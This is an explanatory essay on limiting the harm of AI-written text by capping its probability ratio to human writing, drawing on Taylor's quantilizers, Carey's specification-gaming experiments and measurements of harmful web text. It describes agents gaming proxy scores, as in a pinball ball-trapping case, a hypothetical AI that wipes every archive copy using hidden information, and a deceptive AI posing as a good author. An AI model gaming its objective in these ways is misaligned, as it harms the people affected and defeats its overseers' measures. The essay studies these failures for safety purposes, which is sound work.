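# Limiting the harm of AI-written text by its probability ratio to human writing

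## The bound and the terms it uses

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes by repeatedly computing probabilities for the next small piece of text and picking one at random according to them. Human writing has probabilities too, since people answering a given question are far more likely to write some answers than others. One proposal for limiting the harm of AI-written text compares these two sets of probabilities. If an AI system is never more than C times as likely as people to write any given text in the same situation, then the expected harm of its text is at most C times that of human text. The proof takes one line. The idea comes from Jessica Taylor, who began publishing in 2015 on a design for AI agents that she called a quantilizer.

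The usual way to get a formal guarantee is hard to apply to text. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes combining a world model (a mathematical description of what the system's outputs bring about), a safety specification (a statement of which effects are acceptable) and a verifier, which supplies a proof or a probability bound that the system meets the specification according to the model. Engineers can write the world model for an aircraft controller by hand, but text has its effects through people who read it, think about it and then act. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. One of their hard cases is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice turns out harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline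 cases of harm. They suggest keeping the model interpretable by including a set of things each person might do and having the verifier check every one. This probably wouldn't work for readers of text, because somebody might do something terrible after reading almost anything, so a complete set of possible reactions would rule out nearly every text.

Comparing AI text with human writing avoids the need to predict how readers will react. People already write advice, arguments and instructions, and readers already react to them. If a given text has the same effect whoever wrote it (an assumption that needs checking), the unknown reaction of readers is the same on both sides of the comparison, so it is enough to compare how often the AI and people produce the text. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model one can verify only claims about the relation between a system's inputs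 and its outputs, not claims about outcomes. A limit on probabilities is a claim about inputs and outputs, and the human baseline connects it to outcomes. The resulting guarantee is relative, because the limit allows up to C times the harm that human writing does, even where that harm is large.

### Texts as draws from a distribution

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. One special token marks the end, so each finished text has a definite probability, and the probabilities of all finished texts add up to one. For a text y made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, written in a context x, that probability is a product:

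q(y | x) = q(y₁ | x) · q(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · q(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If a reply consists of two tokens and the end marker, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the reply's probability is their product, 0.01. Longer texts have extremely small probabilities. Two hundred tokens at 0.3 each come to about 10⁻¹⁰⁵. This doesn't affect the argument, which uses only ratios. If a text has probability 10⁻¹⁰⁵ from the AI and 10⁻¹⁰⁶ from people, the AI is ten times as likely as people to write it.

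The context x means the prompt and everything else on which the text and its effect depend. Everything below holds for one context at a time, so the formulas leave x out. (If the limit holds in every context, it also holds on average over contexts, provided that both averages give each context the same weight.)

The output distribution, q, gives the probability of each text that the AI system produces, after any filters or settings that come between the model and the reader. For example, if an operator has a model draw ten candidates and shows the user only the best (best-of-n), q describes the text that the user sees, so the model's own token probabilities are the wrong numbers to use.

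The base distribution, p, gives the probability of each text that people would write in the same context. Nobody has direct access to this distribution, as Jermyn (2022) notes in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*. He proposes training a generative model on human text and using that as the base distribution. For now, p refers to the true human distribution.

The density ratio of a text is q(y) divided by p(y), or how many times likelier the AI is than people to produce it. The multiple, C, is the largest density ratio the system may have for any text. C can't be less than 1, because both sets of probabilities add up to one, so q can't be smaller than p for every text. If C = 1, the AI must produce each text with the same probability as people do. If people would never write some text, p(y) is zero and the AI may never write it either, however large C is.

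The last term, h(y), is the expected harm, in any unit, if text y goes out in this context, averaged over everyone who might read it and everything they might then do. It depends on psychology and sociology that no one can write down, but the argument assumes only that every text has such a value and that the value is never negative. The baseline harm, E_p[h], is the average of h over human writing.

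### The inequality and its proof

If q(y) ≤ C · p(y) for every text y, and h(y) ≥ 0 for every text y, then

E_q[h] ≤ C · E_p[h].

For the proof, write the expected harm of the AI's text as a sum over all texts and replace each q(y) by the larger number C · p(y):

E_q[h] = Σ q(y) h(y) ≤ Σ C · p(y) h(y) = C · E_p[h].

The proof needs the condition on h because its middle step multiplies both sides of q(y) ≤ C · p(y) by h(y), which preserves the inequality only if h(y) isn't negative. The condition on q must hold for every text. A system that exceeds the limit on just one text could put a large share of its probability on that text, and the proof would not cap the harm.

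Suppose that people would write one of a thousand different replies, each with probability 0.001, and that one reply does 100 units of harm while the others do none. The baseline expected harm is 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. An AI system limited to C = 10 times the human probability of any reply gives the harmful one with probability at most 0.01, so its expected harm is at most 0.01 × 100 = 1, ten times the baseline. This calculation doesn't require anyone to know which replies are harmful or how many there are. If the same baseline harm of 0.1 came from a hundred replies that each do one unit of harm, the cap would still be 1.

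Suppose a system with no limit scores the thousand replies and always returns the one with the highest score. If that is the bad reply, the expected harm is 100, a thousand times the baseline. This could happen without malice or even a very bad scoring method, since the bad reply might look the most helpful.

The bound also covers probabilities as a special case. Let h(y) be 1 for every text of some unwanted kind, such as replies that recommend a dangerous dose of a drug, and 0 for all other texts. Expected harm is then the probability of such a reply. If people write them one time in a million, an AI with C = 10 writes them at most one time in a hundred thousand. If people write them 30% of the time, the same AI's bound is 3, which is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. The bound's usefulness therefore depends on both C and the human baseline, and a low baseline helps as much as a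 small C.

The result assumes unusually little about the world. Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world models on a scale from 0 to 5, and at the top they put safety specifications that hold across all possible worlds and so need no world model. The inequality comes close to that level in that it holds for every non-negative h, whether readers are gullible or sceptical. But turning "at most ten times the baseline" into an amount of harm requires knowing the baseline, which has to be measured in the actual world.

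### Where the idea comes from

Taylor came to the inequality through a different problem, the behaviour of AI agents that maximise an objective. She was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research organisation. *Quantilization*, a topic page on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of the later discussion, dates her first post on the subject to 28 September 2015. AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* lists her paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, among the papers from a workshop at the AAAI-16 conference. The abstract, reprinted in MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market and whose objective ignores whether it causes a crash. The objective leaves out something the agent's operators care about, and an agent that searches hard for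 the highest score may well exploit that omission.

The operator of a language model wants helpful or accurate replies. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that checking replies for such qualities takes careful human work, so the company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which replies people would prefer. This prediction is a proxy score, an imperfect measure of usefulness that a system can use to rank candidate texts. OpenAI warns against optimising a proxy too much. Goodhart's law, the observation from economics that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, also applies to reward models.

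Taylor's answer was to optimise only by a fixed amount. A quantilizer ranks the texts of the base distribution by the proxy score, keeps the best-scoring ones that together make up a fraction 1/C of the probability, and draws one of those in proportion to p. (If a text straddles the cut-off, the quantilizer counts only the part of its probability that fits.) Texts outside the top fraction get probability zero, and each p(y) inside it is multiplied by C so that the probabilities add up to one. The density ratio therefore never exceeds C, and the harm bound applies. With the thousand equally likely replies and C = 10, the quantilizer draws from the hundred with the highest scores. If the bad reply is among them, it comes up one time in a hundred, for an expected harm of exactly 1. Otherwise it never comes up.

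In Taylor's terms, this is a 0.1-quantilizer. By MIRI's account of her rule, its expected harm is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and for a 0.01-quantilizer the factor is 100. *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019), which restates her theorems, uses q for the fraction (here 1/C) and t for the largest density ratio (here C). With a fraction of 1, the quantilizer simply imitates the base distribution, and as the fraction shrinks towards 0, it turns into a maximizer. Any other system that respects the limit has the same harm bound, but Taylor proved that none gets a higher proxy score than the quantilizer.

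MIRI's examples suggest why a cap on probability might prevent harm that no one foresaw. Suppose an AI system has to lower cancer rates, and its badly written objective gives a high score to a plan that does so by spreading another fatal illness. People hardly ever propose such plans, so the base distribution gives this one a tiny probability, which a quantilizer can multiply by at most C. The same reasoning applies to the worry that an agent that settles for "good enough" might get there by building a maximizer and handing it the job. If people would find it bizarre to delegate in that way, the quantilizer will rarely do it.

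Jermyn doubts that the bound helps much. He argues that a quantilizer becomes more capable than the human-text model underneath it only by choosing outputs that the model rarely gives, and that this also makes it more dangerous. A commenter replied under his post that quantilizers were only ever supposed to be safer than other kinds of systems, not safer than such a model. Both points seem right. Since C is at least 1, the inequality can never show that a system does less harm than people do, but it is useful when someone intends to pick outputs by a score anyway. A commenter under *Explained simply quantilizers* says the method suits situations where it is easy to specify a policy known to be safe, but hard to say anything about the harm of actions except that it is never negative. AI-written text meets the second condition very well. Whether it meets the first depends on how safe human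 writing is, which varies greatly with the writer and the subject.

LessWrong's page describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical, buildable design. According to MIRI, Taylor herself found that quantilizers depend heavily on the choice of base distribution and do badly in repeated games and wherever ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. So a team that wants to build a system with this guarantee, or an auditor judging someone else's claim to have one, has to take several steps before the one-line proof is useful. They first check that the harm meets the proof's conditions. Next they choose whose writing counts as the baseline and measure how much harm it does. Because they can't look up p, they replace it with a learned base, a language model trained on human text, and allow for its errors. Then they have to generate text that stays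 within the limit, rather than rely on a popular substitute, a penalty on the average divergence from the base, which gives a weaker assurance. After that they set C, which gets harder with long texts, conversations of many turns and millions of users. Finally, they measure how much usefulness the limit has removed.

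## Checking that the harm meets the conditions of the bound

Taylor proved that no system within the limit outscores the quantilizer, and a companion theorem shows that nobody can tighten the harm bound without knowing more about the harm. Both results depend on conditions that real harms may not meet. An auditor can check most of these conditions before measuring anything.

### Why only the largest ratio counts

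Suppose that an AI system's density ratio varies from text to text and reaches its maximum, 10, on a single text. Human writing does 0.1 units of harm on average, but nobody knows which texts do it. In the worst case, all of the harm comes from that one text, and the AI's expected harm is exactly ten times the baseline. The same worst case can be constructed for any system if the text with the largest ratio has harm equal to the baseline harm divided by p(y), its probability in human writing, and every other text has none. So no system can have a better worst-case guarantee than its largest density ratio allows, however cautious it is on other texts.

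If the AI sometimes writes a text that people never would, that text could do any amount of harm without affecting the baseline, so there is no guarantee. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that when the possible actions form a continuum, each has probability zero, so a system that always chooses one best action has no guarantee, even if its score rewards resemblance to human behaviour. Texts don't form a continuum, but the guarantee can still be too weak to be useful. If a system always returns the same two-hundred-token reply, and people would write that reply with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁵, the density ratio is 10¹⁰⁵.

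Since only the largest ratio matters, a system gains nothing by staying below C on the texts that score best. If a system within the limit sometimes returns a text from outside the top fraction 1/C, at least one top text must be below the maximum probability the limit allows it, because those maximums add up to exactly one. Moving probability from the lower-scoring texts to that text never lowers the average score and needn't break the limit. Enough of these moves turn the system into a quantilizer. With a thousand equally likely human replies scored from 1 to 1,000, the human average is 500.5. For C = 10, the quantilizer averages 950.5, the highest average possible within the limit.

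In a second post, which LessWrong dates to 9 January 2016, Taylor treated the proxy score as an estimate of a text's true value that is too high by at most a known amount, on average, over the base distribution. The strategy with the best guaranteed true value is then either a quantilizer or doing nothing. For example, suppose score and harm share a unit, the baseline harm is 0.1 and C = 10. A quantilizer with an average score of 3 has a guaranteed value of 3 − 10 × 0.1 = 2. If its average score were 0.8, the guarantee would be −0.2, and returning no text would be better unless another value of C had a positive guarantee.

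Even the best system within the limit may not be worth using. Stuart Armstrong described several ways in which quantilizers fail when actions with high proxy scores have hidden harms. Suppose that the ten highest-scoring replies each do 10 units of harm and the rest do none, so that the baseline is again 0.1. With C = 2, the quantilizer draws from the top five hundred replies. Its expected harm is only 0.2 units, but its average score is 750.5, which may be too mediocre to be useful. With C = 100, it draws only from the ten harmful replies and does 10 units of harm every time. If high scores always come with great harm, no value of C helps, though Armstrong took this mainly as a sign that someone had chosen a terrible proxy. He also considered drawing from all actions that score within some percentage of the best one. This design is less likely to choose mediocre actions but more likely to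 choose harmful ones. It also doesn't hold the probability ratio to a fixed multiple, because if one reply scores far above the rest, the system returns it every time.

The failures above leave the harm bound valid, but those below either invalidate it or mean that it limits something other than the harm people care about.

### Benefits that the proxy score misses

The proof fails if good that the proxy score doesn't measure counts as negative harm. Suppose that one of the thousand replies does 100 units of harm and another does 100 units of good. The baseline harm is then zero, and so is ten times the baseline. But an AI system that writes the harmful reply with probability 0.01 and never writes the good one does 1 unit of expected harm. If the harm and the good are each a million units instead, the baseline is still zero, but the AI's expected harm is 10,000 units.

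Carey uses a construction like this to work out which strategy has the best guarantee. He calls whatever the score leaves out, good or bad, the "implicit reward", and assumes that people's own behaviour loses at most a known amount of it on average. If the implicit reward has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation of people has any guarantee, because every other strategy does some things more often than people do and other things less often. If the implicit reward has a ceiling but no floor, quantilizing has the best guarantee. If it has a floor but no ceiling, the best guarantee comes from either imitating people or simply taking the highest score, and quantilizing is worse than the better of those two.

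The case with a floor matters for text whenever no reply can do much damage. If the worst possible reply does 0.5 units of harm, a bound of 1 adds no protection, and the operator may as well return the reply with the best score.

Carey also compared the strategies on three simulated tasks, each with a score that an agent could game. In pinball, for example, the agent could trap the ball bouncing between two bumpers indefinitely, which Carey's hidden penalty counted against it. Agents that maximised the score gamed it in all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers. Compared with plain imitation, a quantilizer that copied the top 1% of human attempts was substantially better at making a simulated robot hop, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two tasks. One of these was pinball, the only task where the theory gives them a guarantee. This doesn't contradict the theorem,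 which only limits the loss and doesn't guarantee an improvement. Carey's quantilizers also learned from a sample of human play and only approximated the ideal distribution. Still, the guarantee is probably a weaker predictor of good performance than a reader might expect.

An auditor who finds benefits mixed into the harm measure can repair the bound if the good that one text can do has a known ceiling, c. Adding c to every value of h makes them all non-negative, so the bound applies to the new values. Subtracting c again gives

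E_q[h] ≤ C · E_p[h] + (C − 1) · c,

which matches Carey's extension of Taylor's guarantee. With C = 10, a baseline of 0.1 and c = 0.5, the bound rises from 1 to 5.5. With c = 100 it is 901, which is probably vacuous.

It is usually simpler to count only the damage in h, not the benefits. The bound then holds, but it doesn't limit how much good the system fails to do. Suppose one person in a thousand would answer a question about a headache by telling the asker to go to hospital at once, and this reply does 100 units of good. The reply is alarming, so its proxy score is low and a quantilizer never returns it. The average asker loses 0.1 units of benefit, which the harm bound doesn't count.

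Counting the missing warning as harm doesn't work either. Every reply except the warning would then do 100 units of harm, so the baseline would be 99.9, and ten times that is more than the harm any reply could do. A better fix is for the system to return an ordinary draw from the base distribution half the time, so that it gives the warning at least half as often as people do. The other half of the time, it can use a quantilizer with a multiple of 19 and stay within C = 10 overall, because 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 19 = 10. This lowers the average score from 950.5 to about 737 in the example with a thousand scored replies.

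### The same words from a different author

The proof uses the same function h for the AI's writing and for people's, so a given text must do the same harm whoever wrote it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, needed a similar condition for agents that learn to act by copying a person. Their notation allows the environment's response to an action to depend on who chose it, but some of their bounds hold only in a "fair" environment, which responds the same way whoever chose the action.

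Readers who don't know who wrote a text can't react to its authorship, and people do struggle to tell AI text from human text, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*. But the European Union's AI Act requires labels on AI-generated content, so many readers will know. The experiment behind that policy brief, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), tested whether knowing makes a difference. The researchers showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. This is the right design for checking the condition because only the supposed author changes.

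The messages moved readers' views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far their views moved, how accurate they judged the message to be or whether they meant to share it. This supports the condition for policy arguments from a supposed expert. It doesn't rule out a small effect of the labels, and persuasion isn't the same as harm. The result seems much less likely to hold for texts whose effect depends on who wrote them, such as an apology or an eyewitness account.

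An auditor should not test this condition by comparing human and AI texts that differ in wording as well as authorship. The persuasion study in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) made this kind of comparison. Its 7,996 readers read both human and AI paragraphs, and the researchers compared how far each kind moved their opinions. If the AI paragraphs persuade more people because the AI chooses more persuasive words, the condition still holds, because the density ratio already accounts for word choice.

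Where authorship does affect harm, the problem is fairly easy to fix. If AI authorship makes a text at most 1.5 times as harmful, a multiple of 10 gives a harm factor of 15. Alternatively, the auditor can measure the baseline by showing readers human-written replies in the chatbot's window under its usual label. This involves some deception, but it makes both sets of replies appear to have the same author.

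Reach is harder to deal with, because the harm that the same words do depends on how many people read them. A person who answers a question often has one reader, while an operator may show a single AI answer to a million. The context should therefore include reach, so that the baseline is what people would write, probably with more care, if they knew that a million others would read it.

Even with the right baseline, showing everyone the same text carries a risk that the bound doesn't capture. Suppose the AI has a 1% chance of returning a reply that does 100 units of harm to each reader. If it draws a new reply for each of a million readers, about ten thousand of them get the bad one. If it draws one reply and shows it to everyone, there is a 1% chance that all million get the bad one. The expected harm is a million units either way. But if the harm grows faster than the number of readers,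 as when everyone withdraws money from the same bank on the same morning, the expected harm is also higher with a single draw.

### Facts that affect both the answer and the harm

An AI system can match human frequencies exactly and still do far more harm than people if it has information that the comparison leaves out. Suppose an office keeps ten copies of an archive. Each copy is on one of a pair of identical drives, and the other drive is blank. For each pair, someone asks which drive to wipe. People can only guess, so each answer is wrong half the time. The office loses the archive only if all ten answers are wrong, which has a 1 in 1,024 (2¹⁰) chance of happening.

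The AI can read a log of which drives hold the copies, and it gives the wrong answer for every pair. Even without malice, a system rewarded for freeing up space would tend to pick the drives with data on them.

The AI destroys the archive every time, but an auditor who collects answers from many such offices will find nothing unusual. The copies are on the left-hand or right-hand drive of each pair at random, so the AI's answers are "left" or "right" at random too. The AI gives each of the 1,024 possible sequences of answers with probability 1/1,024, and so do people. Every density ratio is therefore 1, which under the bound would mean that the AI does no more harm than people.

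The error is in averaging over offices. In any one office, the AI gives its sequence of answers with probability 1, while people give that sequence with probability 1/1,024. The density ratio is therefore 1,024, and a bound with C = 1,024 allows exactly the harm that occurs. The averaged comparison assigns each sequence its average harm across offices, which is low because a given sequence is disastrous in only one office out of 1,024. This understates the AI's harm, because the AI gives each sequence only in the offices where it is disastrous.

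The limit on the ratio therefore has to hold given every fact that both influences the AI's answer and changes the harm. The ratio can safely be averaged over anything else. For instance, the random numbers a language model uses to pick its tokens influence the answer, but they don't change the answer's effect on a reader. Real systems have a lot of information that does both, including search results, users' files and records of earlier conversations. A model may also infer a reader's age or state of mind from how the reader writes.

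An operator can fix this by computing the density ratio for each reply as the system writes it, using the model's full input, instead of comparing frequencies over many cases. The model's probabilities already reflect whatever it has inferred from the log. In the office example, each answer has a ratio of 2 and the ten together have a ratio of 1,024, so a limit of C = 10 on the whole sequence would keep the probability of the disaster to at most 10/1,024. An outside auditor who sees only finished replies can't compute these ratios, and if each office asks once, the replies look like coin tosses however many the auditor collects. Anyone who claims the guarantee should therefore be able to show how they computed q and what information the model had at the time.

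### Harms that no single text causes

The function h assigns a harm to each text separately, but some harms, such as shifts in public opinion, come only from many texts together. Suppose that a million people each ask whether to vote for a proposal and then do as the reply suggests. If humans wrote the replies, 48% would favour the proposal, and it would almost certainly fail. An AI system with C = 1.1 could favour it in up to 52.8% of replies, and it would then almost certainly pass. If the proposal is harmful, a C only slightly above 1 can therefore raise the probability of harm from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

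The inequality still holds here, but it limits the harm of each reply rather than their combined effect on the vote. No single reply decides the vote, so each does almost no harm on its own, and multiplying that harm by 1.1 still gives almost none. Real readers are less obedient than these, but the messages in the labelling experiment moved opinions by almost ten points.

A subtler harm of this kind is a false picture of what other people think. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* is about AI help that distorts how a writer's views come across. One distorted paragraph may matter little, but the same slant in thousands of them could mislead readers about public opinion. Experiments on single texts would miss this. In the persuasion study, each reader gave an opinion on each of five propositions, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after reading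 a single paragraph. That paragraph was either about the proposition or, as a control, about an unrelated topic such as coral reefs. Nobody read two paragraphs about the same proposition. This is a sensible way to estimate the effect of one paragraph, but it can't detect the effect of reading fifty that lean the same way.

Other harms fail the condition too, such as a loss of variety in what people read, or a flood of passable submissions that overwhelms an editor. Harm that builds up over a conversation fails it if the auditor looks at one reply at a time. If the harms of separate texts simply add up, the bound still holds, and the total is at most C times the harm people would do with the same number of texts. Otherwise the auditor has to treat the whole collection as one long text and limit its density ratio. This may work for a short conversation. For the million replies about the vote,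 the ratio of the whole collection could be as high as 1.1 to the millionth power, so the bound is vacuous. An operator who worries about public opinion needs another safeguard, perhaps a direct check on how often the system's replies favour each side.

Even when a harm does belong to a single text, the bound limits only its expected value. An expected harm of 1 could be a certain harm of 1 or a 1% chance of 100. The bound holds for any non-negative function of the text, so an operator who wants to give disasters extra weight can build this into h, for example by squaring the harm. If one reply in a thousand does 100 units of harm, the baseline for squared harm is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. If a hundred replies in a thousand do 1 unit each, it is 0.1. With C = 10, the caps on expected squared harm are 100 and 1, while the cap on ordinary expected harm is 1 in both cases.

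## Choosing the human baseline and measuring its harm

Whose writing counts as the baseline can matter more than the choice of C. Suppose 1% of the people who might answer a question about mixing two drugs would give a dangerous answer and 5% would give a very good one. Among pharmacists, 0.01% would give the dangerous answer and 50% the good one. If the baseline is people in general, an AI system needs C = 10 to give the good answer half the time, which caps dangerous answers at 10%. If the baseline is pharmacists, it needs only C = 1, which caps dangerous answers at 0.01%.

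### Four candidate baselines

Public web text is the easiest baseline to collect. The Common Crawl Foundation regularly copies a large part of the web into an open archive. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) puts the average copy at 2.74 billion pages. Some of these pages contain useful answers, but most don't answer anyone's question. If one page in a million adequately answers a given question, an AI system with C = 100 can give such an answer at most one time in ten thousand. A few per cent of the pages also contain harmful material, according to the measurements below.

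The replies that people in general would write to the same prompt are closer to the intended base distribution. Good answers are much more probable among these replies, but so are jokes, spiteful replies and confident mistakes. Forums and question-and-answer sites supply samples, but a typical question there has only a few replies, all from people who chose to answer. An auditor who needs more samples can pay a random sample of people to reply.

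A qualified and well-meaning professional would write far fewer dangerous replies and more good ones, but samples of professional writing are expensive. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) recruited 101 American doctors to write treatment plans for 100 cases modelled on real requests for a specialist's advice. Each doctor wrote six plans, so each case had about six. Professionals also leave things out. The study scored each plan on both wrong and missing recommendations, and even the doctors who had an AI assistant scored lower than many AI systems alone. An operator who keeps a medical AI system close to this baseline might therefore make it less thorough.

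Experts can read every text in a small vetted corpus, so the operator knows the corpus's harm as well as the experts can judge it. But every text outside the corpus has probability zero, so the AI can only repeat what is in it, and many questions will have no answer there. The experts also have to consider the question when they vet an answer, because a dose that is right for an adult may be wrong for a child. A model trained on the corpus could write new answers, but the experts would not have vetted them.

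For advice, professionals' writing seems the best baseline. No one can collect enough of it to use directly, so an operator will approximate it with a trained model and check the model against real samples.

### Requests that most people would ignore

Whichever group the operator chooses, the baseline has to be what that group would write in the same context. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the context matters. Mendu and colleagues took 10,376 snippets from web pages, cut each where a harmful continuation seemed most likely, and had six base models (language models trained only to continue text) write the next 200 tokens. The resulting texts were labelled toxic about 10% of the time when the opening was harmless and 76% of the time when it was toxic. The gap is partly due to the label covering the opening as well as the continuation. Even so,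 they found toxic material on only 4.1% of ordinary web pages, so a model that only imitates its training text (C = 1) may well produce toxic text at more than ten times the web-wide rate after a toxic opening.

Malicious requests raise a further problem because the people who answer them are not typical. Suppose a thousand people see a request for help with poisoning a neighbour. Of these, 990 scroll past, eight tell the asker to stop, and two give instructions. If we count only the ten replies, the baseline rate of harm is 20%, and with C = 10 the bound on the probability of harm is 2, which is vacuous because no probability exceeds 1. If we also count silence, the baseline is 0.2% and the bound is 2%. The base distribution should therefore include silence as an empty text, with probability 0.99 in this example.

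The same rule also restricts answers to harmless questions. Most people would also scroll past a stranger's question about a wine stain. If 99% did so, all the answers together would have probability 0.01, and an AI system with C = 10 could answer at most 10% of the time. This is another reason to prefer a professional baseline. A pharmacist at the counter answers nearly every ordinary question and refuses nearly every request for poison, and the refusal is a high-probability text.

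If the AI shows a standard refusal message where people would say nothing, the density ratio is infinite, because nobody would write that message. An auditor can avoid this by treating the message and silence as a single outcome, as long as the message does no more harm than silence.

Silence can also be harmful, though. Wu and colleagues scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing and found a potential for severe harm in 37% of their cases. Counting that harm makes the bound nearly useless, as with the missing hospital warning. Where nearly everyone stays silent, the baseline is already about 0.37, so the bound exceeds 1 at C = 3. If the auditor leaves that harm out, the bound applies to less than a fifth of the severe errors that the AI systems in the study made, because more than 80% were omissions. The operator of a medical system would need a separate test for omissions.

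### Asking a model for a good and capable author

In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn proposes getting the professional baseline by prompting a model trained on human text. The prompt describes the model as a good person with a certain task and introduces a description of how this person intends to do it. The model should then write the description as such a person would.

There is some reason to expect this to work. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) describes a common hypothesis that a language model predicts text more easily if it can infer the author's traits and values, so training on many authors teaches it to simulate many authors. A prompt can then select among them, but imperfectly, as Jermyn admits, because someone who wrongly believes they are good would fit the same prompt.

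A good person with average abilities may not be much help, so Jermyn considers asking for one who is also extremely capable. He objects that this allows more dangerous authors. The model might play a biologist who invents something very beneficial that also makes engineered pandemics more likely. He notes that this problem isn't specific to AI, since giving people more capability has the same drawback. Keeping the best of many samples favours even rarer authors, perhaps including a deceptive AI posing as a good biologist.

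Asking for extreme capability in the prompt could greatly raise the baseline. Suppose that 1% of the authors who fit the "good person" prompt are not good, that each of their texts does 1 unit of harm and that the other texts do none. The baseline harm is then 0.01. Now suppose the prompt also asks for extreme capability. The share of bad authors might stay at 1%, but if each of their texts now does 1,000 units of harm, the baseline is 10. With C = 10, the cap rises from 0.1 to 100, but an auditor who measured the baseline with the old prompt would still calculate a cap of 0.1.

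The operator should measure harm with the exact prompt that the system will use, and that prompt should ask for a kind of author who is common in the training data. For example, asking for a practising pharmacist is safer than asking for the best pharmacologist in history. Jermyn thinks it is hard to get a model to imitate the intended author reliably, but that it might be possible for common kinds of author. It may also help to require the system to stay within the limit relative to each of several separately trained models.

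Minder and colleagues instead added text in the desired author's voice to the training data. They had an AI model write short first-person reflections based on a written set of values, then inserted them into about 10% of the training documents. Models that saw these reflections from the start of training followed the values more closely and were harder to trick into harmful replies. This may be a good way to train an assistant, but it doesn't provide a human baseline, because no person wrote the reflections and measurements of human harm don't apply to their author.

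### AI-written text in the baseline

A good deal of what looks like human writing on the web now comes from AI. Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that in August 2026, about 24% of pages with enough text to analyse contained AI-generated or AI-edited text, up from near zero before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

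Visokay and colleagues accounted for the mistakes that AI-text detectors make. They ran one detector on every page and a second on the English ones. They used pages from before 2022, when there was little AI text, to estimate how often the detectors raise false alarms, and text of known authorship to estimate how often they miss AI text. They then used a statistical model to correct the estimated share of AI text separately for different languages, page lengths and kinds of site. This makes the overall share fairly trustworthy, but it doesn't make the detectors reliable for any single page. The figure also includes human writing polished with AI, so it overstates the share that AI wrote from scratch.

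The contamination is uneven, which helps an operator choose sources. The estimate is 29.5% for .com pages, but 6.1% for .edu and 5.8% for .gov. It is 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. The figures for sites where people reply to each other are older. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites a study of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024 that put the AI-written share at about 2.5%, and an estimate of roughly 40% for news contributions on Medium and Quora. Given the growth elsewhere, the Reddit figure is probably too low now.

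AI text in the baseline weakens the guarantee because it gives some probability to texts that people would never write. Suppose AI text makes up 24% of the corpus in some context, and 1% of this AI text is a particular false claim that no person would make. The claim then has probability 0.0024 in the corpus, so a system with C = 10 may produce it up to 2.4% of the time, whereas a baseline of only human writing would not allow it at all.

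The problem can also compound. Let b be the harm of purely human writing, and suppose that the 24% of the corpus written by AI came from systems that do as much harm as C = 10 allows. The harm of the mixed corpus is then 0.76b + 0.24 × 10b = 3.16b. A new system that keeps within ten times the harm of this corpus may do 31.6 times as much harm as human writing, even though its operator could sincerely say that C is 10.

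The simplest remedy is to use only pages from before 2022, but this excludes everything people have written since. For newer subjects, an operator can commission writing under supervision. Wu and colleagues did this in one part of their study, letting doctors use their usual references but no AI tools. They report that 66% of American doctors now use language models, so a sample of professional writing collected without such a rule would probably contain a lot of AI text.

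### How much web text is harmful

Mendu and colleagues classified a million pages from each of three collections: raw Common Crawl and two filtered collections for training language models, C4 and FineWeb. They called a page toxic if it promoted harm or was explicitly harmful in one of five areas: hate and violence, ideological harm (such as misinformation), sexual content, illegal activities and self-harm. They put pages that only discussed these subjects, such as news reports or medical advice, in a separate class called topical.

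| Collection | Toxic | Topical |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% |

Minder and colleagues report a similar figure for a newer collection. They used a classifier to score about 500 million documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and treated a score of 3 or more as harmful. The harmful documents contained 5.5% of the collection's tokens.

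Neither definition gives the h that an operator needs. More than half of the toxic share in Common Crawl is sexual content, which may matter little to someone who runs a tax adviser, while a sincere but wrong answer about tax would count as safe. The figures also describe whole pages rather than replies to a prompt. Still, they give a sense of scale and suggest that raw web text is a poor baseline, because with C = 10, a rate of 4.1% in human text allows up to 41% in the model's text.

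A classifier's misses matter much more than its false alarms. Missing harmful pages lowers the measured baseline, so the stated cap is too low and may be false. False alarms raise the baseline, which makes the cap looser than necessary but still true. An auditor who rereads only the flagged pages will find the false alarms but none of the misses. Mendu and colleagues tested their classifier for both errors on 491 pages labelled by experts. Of the pages it called toxic, 87% were toxic, and it found 79% of all the toxic pages. A cautious auditor could leave the false alarms uncorrected and divide 4.1% by 0.79, which gives 5.2%.

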